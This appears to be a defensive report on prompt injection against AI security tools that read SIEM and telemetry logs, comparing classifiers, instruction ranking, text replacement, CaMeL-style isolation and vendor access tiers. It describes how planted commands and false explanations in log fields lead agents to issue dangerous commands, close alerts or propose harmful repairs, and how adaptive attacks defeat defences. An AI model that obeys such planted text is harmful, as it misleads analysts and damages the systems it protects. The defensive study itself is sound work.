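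A fixed answer may also prevent a reviewer from noticing a problem. A free-text explanation might mention an approval that the reviewer knows nobody gave, but a bare label looks the same whether or not injected text influenced it.

The choice of permitted answers matters more than the fact that they are fixed. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the fields that support any benign judgement. They would let it recommend inaction only when the evidence is explicit and software can check it. For severe alerts, a team could leave "close" off the list of permitted answers, so the worst result of a successful injection would usually be an unnecessary escalation. In Google's example playbook, by contrast, one of the triage agent's permitted verdicts can close the alert.

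### Classifiers that screen text

A classifier is a separate model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmless text and likely injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a commercial example, and developers can add it to applications and agents that they build in Foundry. An administrator makes three choices, according to Microsoft's documentation:

1. The administrator selects the kind of attack to look for. User prompt attacks come from the person using the model, and document attacks come from third-party content such as emails or web pages.
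2. The administrator selects where to scan. The options are the user's input and the response from a tool.
3. The administrator decides whether Prompt Shields should block what it finds or only annotate it.

Each request then returns two values: whether Prompt Shields detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. Scanning tool responses is essential for an AI security tool because SIEM search results normally arrive in them. If the administrator selected only user input, Prompt Shields would examine the analyst's question but not the log records.

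The documentation lists the kinds of document attack that Prompt Shields recognises. Most are commands, for example to hide information, gain access to systems, delete data or spread malware. Others include invented conversations and encoded text. A false explanation, such as a note that the traffic came from a scheduled scan, does not fit easily into the list, because it contains no command and the same note would be true in many logs.

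In LogJack, Shah ran the 32 attack log entries through four screening products. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and an open-source classifier from Protect AI each detected one, though the classifier also raised a false alarm on a harmless entry. Google's Model Armor detected none, and the Amazon product did not inspect tool results.

Shah reports that the products detected the same planted text when it appeared without the surrounding log format. The format probably matters because classifiers are trained mainly on blunt attempts to override a model. Timestamps, service names and references to repair procedures make a planted command look like routine operations. Some real incident reports also include commands for the reader to run, and a classifier cannot determine from the wording alone who wrote them.

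The set of entries is small, Shah wrote them all by hand, and the paper does not specify the Prompt Shields settings. Other settings might have produced better results. But three detectors from different makers missed nearly everything, so a SOC has good reason to test a classifier on its own log formats before relying on it. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its safety guardrails.

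False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem in security data than in office documents, because logs are full of attack strings. Microsoft suggests switching from blocking to annotation, or exempting trusted sources from the scan. A SOC should be careful with exemptions, because outsiders wrote much of the text in its SIEM, even though the SIEM itself is a trusted system. Exempting it would switch off the scan where it is most useful.

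If the tool blocks records that trigger the classifier, an attacker could hide a record from the model by planting an obvious injection in it. Annotating the record instead avoids this, provided that the flag reaches a person or changes what the tool does next.

The main model may also detect an injection without a separate classifier, but detection is not enough to prevent dangerous commands. In LogJack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified an injection in 71.9% of trials and never issued the exact planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. It issued none on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced those commands. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials but also in 18% of trials with harmless logs, so much of its problem may be a general tendency to issue such commands.

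Gemini 2.5 Pro failed differently. In one case it identified the planted command as suspicious and removed a web address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting in a production system.

Microsoft's researchers are also studying a method that examines the model's behaviour instead of the text. They compare how the model responds to a task with and without the retrieved documents, looking for signs that the documents have moved it to a different task. This might catch planted text that resembles an ordinary log entry. A false explanation would be harder to detect, because the model would still be doing the task it was given.

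### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give some sources priority over others. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* summarises the research paper that set out the usual ranking: the application's standing instructions first, the user's request second and tool output last. Log records normally arrive as tool output, so the model should follow the analyst's request over an instruction planted in a log whenever the two conflict.

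The ranking is a trained tendency, so there is no formal guarantee that the model will follow it. It also applies only when instructions conflict. Suppose a log field contains a forged note attributing the traffic to a penetration tester. The note contains no instruction, so it doesn't conflict with the analyst's instruction to summarise the logs, and that instruction gives the model no reason to doubt the note. Training a model to ignore planted commands may therefore do little to stop it from believing false explanations in the logs.

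A SOC that buys a model usually cannot train it this way, so in practice the control is the choice of model. In LogJack's fix-problems condition, the share of trials in which a model issued the planted command ranged from 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same developer as Sonnet, was 8.8%, so a customer cannot assume that one developer's models all behave alike. LogJack does not show how much of the variation comes from training on instruction ranking and how much from other differences between the models.

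### Several controls together

In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a combination of controls. Their July 2026 benchmark, LogInject, contains 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial. They tested three production models against attacks with four aims: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output.

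Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across the models, and 88.2% at most. Pandey and Bhujang's undefended average was far lower, at 26.6%, but it includes two kinds of attack that almost always failed. The studies also used different models, attack texts and aims. Neither average is a general success rate for attacks on AI security tools.

Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filters, stronger instructions and output checks. They report that this reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, to a success rate of 8.4%. The reduction is relative to a starting rate that the abstract does not specify, but which appears to be the 88.2% maximum. A fall from 88.2% to 8.4% is a reduction of about 90.5%, which matches the published figure to within rounding, while a fall from the 83.4% average would be a reduction of 89.9%. If the starting rate was the maximum, the 90.4%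 figure describes the most vulnerable case in the test rather than the average model.

A residual rate of 8.4% is still substantial for someone who can send another request at almost no cost.

LogInject also showed that filters checking log entries one at a time can miss an instruction that an attacker spreads across several entries. No single entry looks suspicious, but the model reads them all together. These attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time. A SOC that filters input should therefore also check the assembled batch just before it enters the model's context.

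### Attacks revised to beat a defence

All the log studies so far used attack texts that the researchers had fixed in advance or not tailored to a particular commercial defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to revise the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

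Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the twelve defences were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. The table covers the other ten, which address prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Defence tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
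|---|---|---|
| Instructions and markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Classifiers | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks that the attacker should not know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| Hidden checks that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

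Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a benchmark where the adaptive attack reached 96%. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks therefore shows mainly that a defence stops those particular attacks.

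Human attackers did even better than automated search. In an online competition, more than 500 people collectively succeeded in every scenario they attempted. Automated search succeeded in 69% of the subset of scenarios on which Nasr and colleagues compared the two.

These percentages probably overstate the immediate danger to a SOC. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with ample computing power, and their automated attack on the classifiers received a confidence score after every attempt. An outsider who plants text in a log normally sees no verdict and cannot tell whether a failed attempt was filtered, truncated or ignored by the model. The benchmarks also did not use security logs.

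But anyone can study a published defence, and a determined group could build its own copy of a common product and revise its attack text there before sending anything to the target. Shah's log entries passed Model Armor without this effort, since the ordinary log format was enough.

Nasr and colleagues describe a version of spotlighting that uses special markers and an instruction, whereas Microsoft's preview feature encodes the untrusted text. The 95% rate is strong evidence against relying on markers alone, but it does not directly measure the encoded version.

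Nasr and colleagues still regard classifiers as useful against unsophisticated attacks. They don't think stacking more classifiers solves the problem, because their attacks also worked against combinations. In a SOC, a classifier can reduce the volume of planted text that reaches a model, but the model's permissions should not depend on the classifier.

### Injection figures in recent system cards

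According to their developers, the newest models are much more resistant to prompt injection than the models in the log studies. The developers publish the figures in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a benchmark it built with the security company Gray Swan and government AI institutes in the UK and US. The benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate was 2.0% when an attacker had 15 attempts.

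Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's figures for competitors on the same test. The rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for the smaller Terra model and 43.9% for the smaller Luna model. The article concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

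Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but notes in its summary that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The indirect score is the relevant one for log records. If it is the share of attempts that the model resisted, about one attempt in 35 succeeded. OpenAI's score cannot be compared with Anthropic's 2.0%, because the companies used different tests and Anthropic's figure allows 15 attempts.

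Test results also depend on the kind of attack used. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Fixed tests of this kind showed near-zero attack success rates for defences that adaptive attacks later defeated.

Some of a finished product's resistance to prompt injection comes from software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and in 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, no attacks succeeded in browser tests across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A SOC that builds its own tool on a model should check which of these safeguards it will get.

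Independent figures became available in late 2026 with Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest injection rates, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that organisations can run themselves, had a rate of 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

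Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, although it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Its results support the developers' claims that the best closed models now resist most attacks of this kind. They also suggest that a SOC that prefers an open model because its logs must stay in-house could lose most of that built-in resistance.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks from the security company PromptArmor, is less reassuring about the closed models. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also says its benchmark is the only known one to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate contradicts this.

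| Model | Published result | Who published it | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts | Anthropic | Coding, tool use, graphical interfaces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Anthropic | The same test as Opus 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.13% robustness to indirect injection | OpenAI | OpenAI's own test |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | Independent test with private items |
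| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | The same test as Gemini 4 Argon |

None of the published accounts of these results mentions security logs. Their scenarios involve coding, browsing and office work, where an attack typically succeeds when the agent does something the user did not ask for. If a false explanation led a model to close an alert, such a test might not count the attack as a success, because the agent would still appear to be doing its job.

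The same model's results can also differ between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the exact planted command in LogJack's 160 trials, so the true rate for those entries is at most about 2.3%, given the statistical margin. But Tenet's GhostJacking attack, which also arrived through a log, usually succeeded against the same model in Claude Code. The two tests used different planted text, tools and measures of success.

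## Removing or isolating attacker-written text

Prompt controls leave the attacker's text in the model's input and try to limit its influence. A defender can instead keep that text away from the model that makes the decisions, either by having software replace it with a harmless label or by having a second model with no permissions read it and report back. Neither method depends on the deciding model recognising an injection, but both can hide evidence, because the attacker's text is often what a security tool has to examine.

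### Planted explanations in an IT repair system

The most detailed test of replacing the text comes from AIOps, the use of AI agents in IT operations to diagnose faults in running systems and propose or carry out repairs. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked such agents and then built a defence called AIOpsShield.

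Their attacker knows nothing about the target's internal systems and can only send requests to its public interface. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker sends faulty requests, for example for pages or users that do not exist. The application logs the errors along with the attacker's text.
2. The errors raise an alert, which starts the agent. In the main experiments, the alert required more than 100 web errors within 60 seconds.
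3. The agent reads the logs, finds the planted text and adopts it as the diagnosis.

The planted text gave a false cause for the errors and a matching repair. It did not tell the model to ignore its instructions. The agent kept doing its job of finding a cause and a repair, but the attacker had supplied both. Each repair would have weakened the system by adding a software source that the attacker controlled, installing an older program with known flaws, or loosening a security setting.

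Pasquini and colleagues tested three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. An attack succeeded if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and a manual check of 20 results found no mistakes.

The paper reports an average success rate of 90%, but its breakdown of the failures implies 88.9%, a difference of two trials that does not change the conclusion. It lists 2 failures for a social network, 5 for an online shop and 13 for a hotel-booking application, or 20 in 180 trials. The discrepancy comes from the hotel application, where 13 failures in 60 trials mean a success rate of 78%. The paper gives 82%, which would mean 11 failures.

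The attack worked less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). Both models are old, so these rates are a weak guide to current models. The hotel application was the hardest target because outsiders could influence only its records of requested web addresses. URL encoding garbled the text planted in those records.

For comparison, the team tried ten ordinary injection patterns, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, in the combination that had been easiest to attack. They ran each pattern three times, and none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and ignored it in 42.9%. These percentages fit 28 runs, not the 30 that the design implies. The attacker's route into the logs was the same as before, so the difference in results came from the wording. A SOC that tested its tool only with ordinary patterns could wrongly conclude that the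 tool was safe.

Detectors did little better. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted explanation, and DataSentinel, a research detector, caught 15% of them. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text.

The agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing. In one case, an agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the attacker's explanation. A reviewer could easily take this accurate detail as a sign that the agent had checked the cause.

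### How AIOpsShield replaces untrusted values

AIOpsShield finds every place where an outsider's text can enter the telemetry and replaces the text there before the agent reads it. The setup takes four steps.

1. A crawler lists the application's public inputs. Staff can add any that it misses.
2. A second program sends a harmless marker, a unique string of characters, through each input.
3. AIOpsShield searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including encoded copies. An outsider can write to any field that contains it.
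4. A language model writes a template for each kind of record found. The template splits the record into named parts and lists the parts that held the marker as untrusted. Software checks each template against random strings and sends failures back to the model for correction.

An attacker cannot influence the model during set-up, because the records contain only the defender's own test strings.

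Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the untrusted parts. The table shows this for one failed login to the social network. The attacker has put a false explanation in both the username and the referrer, which is supposed to name the page the visitor came from.

| Part of the record | Original content | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13 June 2025, 14:17:29 | The same |
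| Event | Login failure, user not registered | The same |
| Username | A false explanation of the site's errors | User#12 |
| Client address | The sender's IP address | The same |
| Referrer | The false explanation again | Referrer_url#16 |

The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that User#12 had 40 failed logins or also appears in another log. The original record stays in storage, where a person can read it.

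AIOpsShield needed 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

The result depends on complete coverage, because records that match no template reach the agent unchanged. The test could not fully check coverage, because the set-up used the same crawler and request generator as the attack, and any input these tools missed would probably have been missing from both. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage, since the defender can read the source code and the attacker usually cannot. They recommend checking the templates by hand, and they accept that some records may have no regular structure to match. Coverage can also lapse, for example when a software update changes the wording of a log message.

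To measure AIOpsShield's effect on ordinary work, the team gave an agent 12 repair tasks without any attack and ran each task three times with AIOpsShield and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it. The one-run difference could easily be chance, but the test was limited. The agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not show whether AIOpsShield made it worse. All 12 tasks involved one of two faults, a wrong network port or a missing database user, and an agent can find both without reading text from outsiders.

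### When the attacker's text is the evidence

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against AI tools in a SOC, which read the same kinds of telemetry, but they have not tested this. Direct evidence on telemetry manipulation is scarce. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), Pasquini and colleagues test it directly, while much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents.

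The defence is harder to transfer to security work than the attack, because it relies on three conditions that hold better in IT repair.

| Condition | IT repair | Attack investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The defender can find every field that outsiders can write to | Realistic for one application | Difficult for a SIEM that collects from many products, some of which other companies run |
| Records have a regular structure | Usually true | Usually true, except for raw messages and scripts |
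| Outsiders' text adds little | True for the faults tested | Often false |

The most important condition for removing attacker-written text is that the model doesn't need it for its analysis. As Pandey and Bhujang point out, a prompt injection in a security log sits inside the evidence that the model has to analyse. If software replaces the requested web address with a label, the model can no longer tell an SQL injection attempt from a mistyped link. Replacing domain names would likewise remove the pattern that reveals DNS tunnelling.

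Decoys, which are fake resources that no legitimate user needs, are an extreme case. Any contact with a decoy is suspicious, so if it accepts files, a defender will almost certainly read the text an attacker puts there. Removing that text would discard much of what the decoy had collected. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system that investigates such contacts in cloud storage, where whoever writes or requests a file chooses its name.

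An analyst can count failed sign-ins or find one address that tried many accounts when labels replace the usernames, but needs the real username to decide which employee an attacker targeted. Software could reduce the loss of information by showing any username that exactly matches an existing employee account and replacing only the unknown ones.

Pasquini and colleagues did not measure the loss on security tasks. The nearest measurement is in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields in emails, calendar entries and software discussions. Attackers used these characters to make planted text look like a separate, trustworthy field. Across six models, removing them cut the attack success rate on structured records from 31–43% to 0–3%. It also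 cut the share of ordinary questions that the models answered correctly from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters. Attack logs contain many more of these characters than office documents do, so the loss in a SOC would probably be larger.

### Passing on part of the evidence

A SOC can use software to give the model facts about a hostile string without showing it the string itself. For a web request, these facts might include the length of the address, the detection rules it matched and the number of times it appeared. An attacker cannot write a false explanation into a number. However, somebody must choose the facts in advance, so a new kind of attack may not show up in them.

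A model can extract facts that ordinary software cannot. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a design in which one model reads the untrusted text and passes a second model only restricted types of data, such as true or false, and never free text. For example, the first model might report whether a script downloads a file. Text planted in the script could still make that answer wrong, but it could not give the second model a new instruction.

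Some tools need a log's format more than its contents. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) presents Sieve, in which a model reads sample log lines and writes code to extract the answer from the logs. For partly untrusted logs, the paper suggests removing suspected attacker-controlled content from the samples. Removing it should do little harm, because the code can still search the full records. The paper also suggests generating the code several times and comparing the results, since a planted sample line could lead the model to write code that looks reasonable but returns the wrong answer.

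Another option is to give the model a label in place of the text and let only certain people or programs open the original. An analyst who sees User#12 in a report could click through to the exact text, shown as plain characters with no active links. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for agents' records of their own work, mainly to save storage. Those records would hold identifiers, labels and hashes (short codes computed from the content), with pointers to the full text. A SOC could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the original. The protection is lost if the model making the decisions can open the original itself.

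The tool can also show the analyst where each statement came from. For example, if a report contains the claim "approved security test", the interface can show that it came from a username entered in a login attempt, so the analyst knows to check it against the SOC's own record of approved tests. The survey of IT operations agents likewise recommends comparing a claim with independent signals before acting on it.

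Software has to attach this information, because a model can confuse one field with another. Choi and colleagues added a random code to each genuine field name so that planted text could not convincingly imitate a field. In the test on structured records, attacks then succeeded at most 3% of the time. In a fuller test with an agent, the rate fell only from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the remaining attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a total. A false entry in a list of security events might distort a summary in the same way.

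### The two-model design and CaMeL

In 2023 Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed dividing an agent between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot call tools.

Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL adds a separate program that controls what each piece of data may influence. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, gives a compact account of how it works. Applied to a SOC, it would handle a request to summarise the last hour's failed sign-ins and open a ticket like this:

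1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that runs a query, has the results summarised and puts the summary in a ticket.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the query and stores the records where the privileged model cannot read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the records and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it compares this information with a policy and either allows or refuses the call.

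If a username in those records contains a request to email the logs to an outsider, the request may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no email step and that model cannot add one.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the summary is true, because planted text can still corrupt the values the program uses. If the program also blocked whichever address the quarantined model named as the source, planted text could get an innocent computer blocked, much as it produced false source addresses in the SpiderLabs tests. A policy could prevent this by making the blocking tool accept only an address software had copied from the source-address field.

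Planted text can also influence which of the program's existing steps run. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and do not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee. It is a serious gap for alert triage, because if the program closes alerts that the quarantined model calls benign and escalates the rest, a planted false explanation can get a real alert closed without changing the program.

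Chaining agents creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent searched a database, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinating agent included the search results in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trustworthy and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. In the GhostJacking attack, Sentry's Seer agent similarly passed a false fix to Cursor. In a SOC, the same problem could arise when a triage agent passes its findings to a response agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions.

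### How well CaMeL works in tests

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. According to the summary of the result in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), almost no attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed many of its ordinary tasks.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two injections were counted as successes. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, a case that CaMeL does not claim to cover. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the scoring software wrongly counted the quotation as following the injected instructions. A SOC testing its own tool could make the same scoring mistake, because a good incident report may quote planted text as evidence.

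Later studies used different tasks and attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents. Choi and colleagues planted false data, such as a forged email sender, instead of instructions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attack cases from a classification of injection techniques. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life that an agent cannot fully plan in advance.

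| Study | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer with CaMeL, on a separate benchmark |
| Choi and colleagues, strictest version | 49.1% | 0% | 86.5% without, 36.5% with |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% with |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 0% | 53.3% without, 0% with |

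CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in every study, but it also greatly reduced the amount of work the models completed. The drop was smaller for stronger models. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, it averaged 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL stopped the remaining attacks and reduced completed work by a further 3.2 points on average across all five models.

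The strongest models also gained the least protection from CaMeL. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. Still, a SOC with a recent model may gain little from CaMeL against ordinary planted instructions.

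Choi and colleagues found that false data succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent running GPT-5.2, compared with 0.2% for ordinary instructions. Separating the two models without any policies reduced the false-data rate only to 25.0%, because the quarantined model still extracted the attacker's values and the program used them. With CaMeL's normal policies, false data still succeeded 23.1% of the time, which Choi and colleagues traced to a bug that lost track of where a value came from when the quarantined model extracted it. The strictest version stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended one.

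Policies therefore provide much of the protection, and a SOC would have to write them for its own data and tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports the same trade-off. In one category, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded against CaMeL running the MiMo-v2.5 model with policies switched off. CaMeL blocked every attack once policies were on, but utility collapsed.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft got better results with a related system, FIDES. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), they report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent. FIDES hides data from the main model only when reading it would restrict what the agent may do next, which probably explains part of the difference.

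In *The Devil is in the Context*, a filter that uses a language model to find and delete planted instructions allowed 7.5% of attacks and kept utility at 90%. CaMeL allowed 2.5%, but its utility was only 27.5%. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security may be only two attacks. The filter would probably also miss false explanations, as the detectors did.

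### Investigations that are hard to plan in advance

CaMeL completed no tasks in AgentDyn because its privileged model writes the whole program before any tool returns data. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan after reading something, such as a login request that appears halfway through a purchase. The attacks also failed, but only because the agent got nothing done.

Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls, and that the planner could usually list the possible cases beforehand. Good results on AgentDojo may therefore be weak evidence of performance in a long investigation.

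Costa and colleagues formally distinguish data-independent tasks from data-dependent ones. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data were, as when isolating a named computer. Otherwise it is data-dependent. Finding out how an intruder got in is data-dependent because each discovery determines the next search. For example, an analyst may find an unfamiliar program on one computer, search for it on others and then discover that it arrived by email. Pasquini and colleagues raise the same objection. They think that defences based on policies or expected behaviour, including CaMeL, do not generalise easily to incident response, although they did not test CaMeL.

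The objection is strong, but some features of SOC work make planning easier. CaMeL's privileged model needs the format of a tool's results in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to their tool descriptions, but many security logs already have documented columns. The privileged model can also plan some follow-up searches without reading anything. For example, it can write a step that searches for other events from the same source address, and the interpreter can fill in the address later.

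When the next step depends on the content, the quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, as in FIDES. For example, the main model might receive the answer that a command downloads a file, then search for that file without reading the command.

Another compromise is DRIFT, which Li and colleagues also tested. It lets the agent revise its initial plan but checks the changes. With GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30% of the AgentDyn tasks and allowed less than 1% of attacks. CaMeL completed none of the tasks, while the agent completed 53.3% without a defence.

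AgentDyn probably exaggerates the problem for a SOC as a whole, because it includes only tasks that require replanning. Much SOC work follows the same steps each time, such as looking up an address in threat intelligence, producing a daily report or opening a ticket. A SOC could use a CaMeL-style system for these tasks and keep a more flexible agent for open-ended investigations. The flexible agent would still read attacker-written text, so its permissions would have to limit the damage from a successful injection.

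## Access tiers: which model, which functions and which data

An AI security tool's permissions come from three separate decisions. The model's developer decides which customers can use its most capable cyber models and which requests those models will refuse. The customer decides who can use the tool and change its settings. The customer also decides, often in a different system, which records each person or program can read.

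| Gate | Who controls it | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The model's maker | Which models a customer can use, and which security requests they answer | OpenAI's Daybreak Red |
| Product role | The customer's administrators | Who can use the tool and change its settings | Security Copilot owner |
| Data role | The customer's administrators, separately for each data source | Which records the tool can retrieve | Microsoft Sentinel Reader |

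Users need separate permission for the model, the functions and the data. An analyst with OpenAI's highest approval may have no access to the company's logs, and an administrator who can read every log may be using an ordinary model.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

A penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its systems and report weaknesses, can send a model the same request as a criminal. Model makers therefore block many such requests by default and relax the block for customers they have vetted. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows the rules at the end of November 2026.

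| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Secure coding, threat modelling, general defence | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering | Penetration testing, controlled vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Standard refusals | Usually standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
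| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register at least one physical security key, not just a passkey stored in software. Password sign-in no longer works on these accounts, which makes them harder to steal. An organisation applying for access describes its security work and the workspace it will use. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem.

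After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. On newer models, the user or the software also has to switch it on for each request. A SOC can therefore keep standard refusals for its log assistant while its malware analysts use Blue.

The Blue and Red tiers are not fully separate. According to OpenAI, a Blue user can get fewer refusals on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra if the organisation's workspace also has Red approval. A company that obtains Red approval for its penetration testers may therefore also reduce the refusals its other analysts get from these models.

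### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as two configurations of the same underlying model, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available, and its classifiers block high-risk security tasks such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a security request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users.

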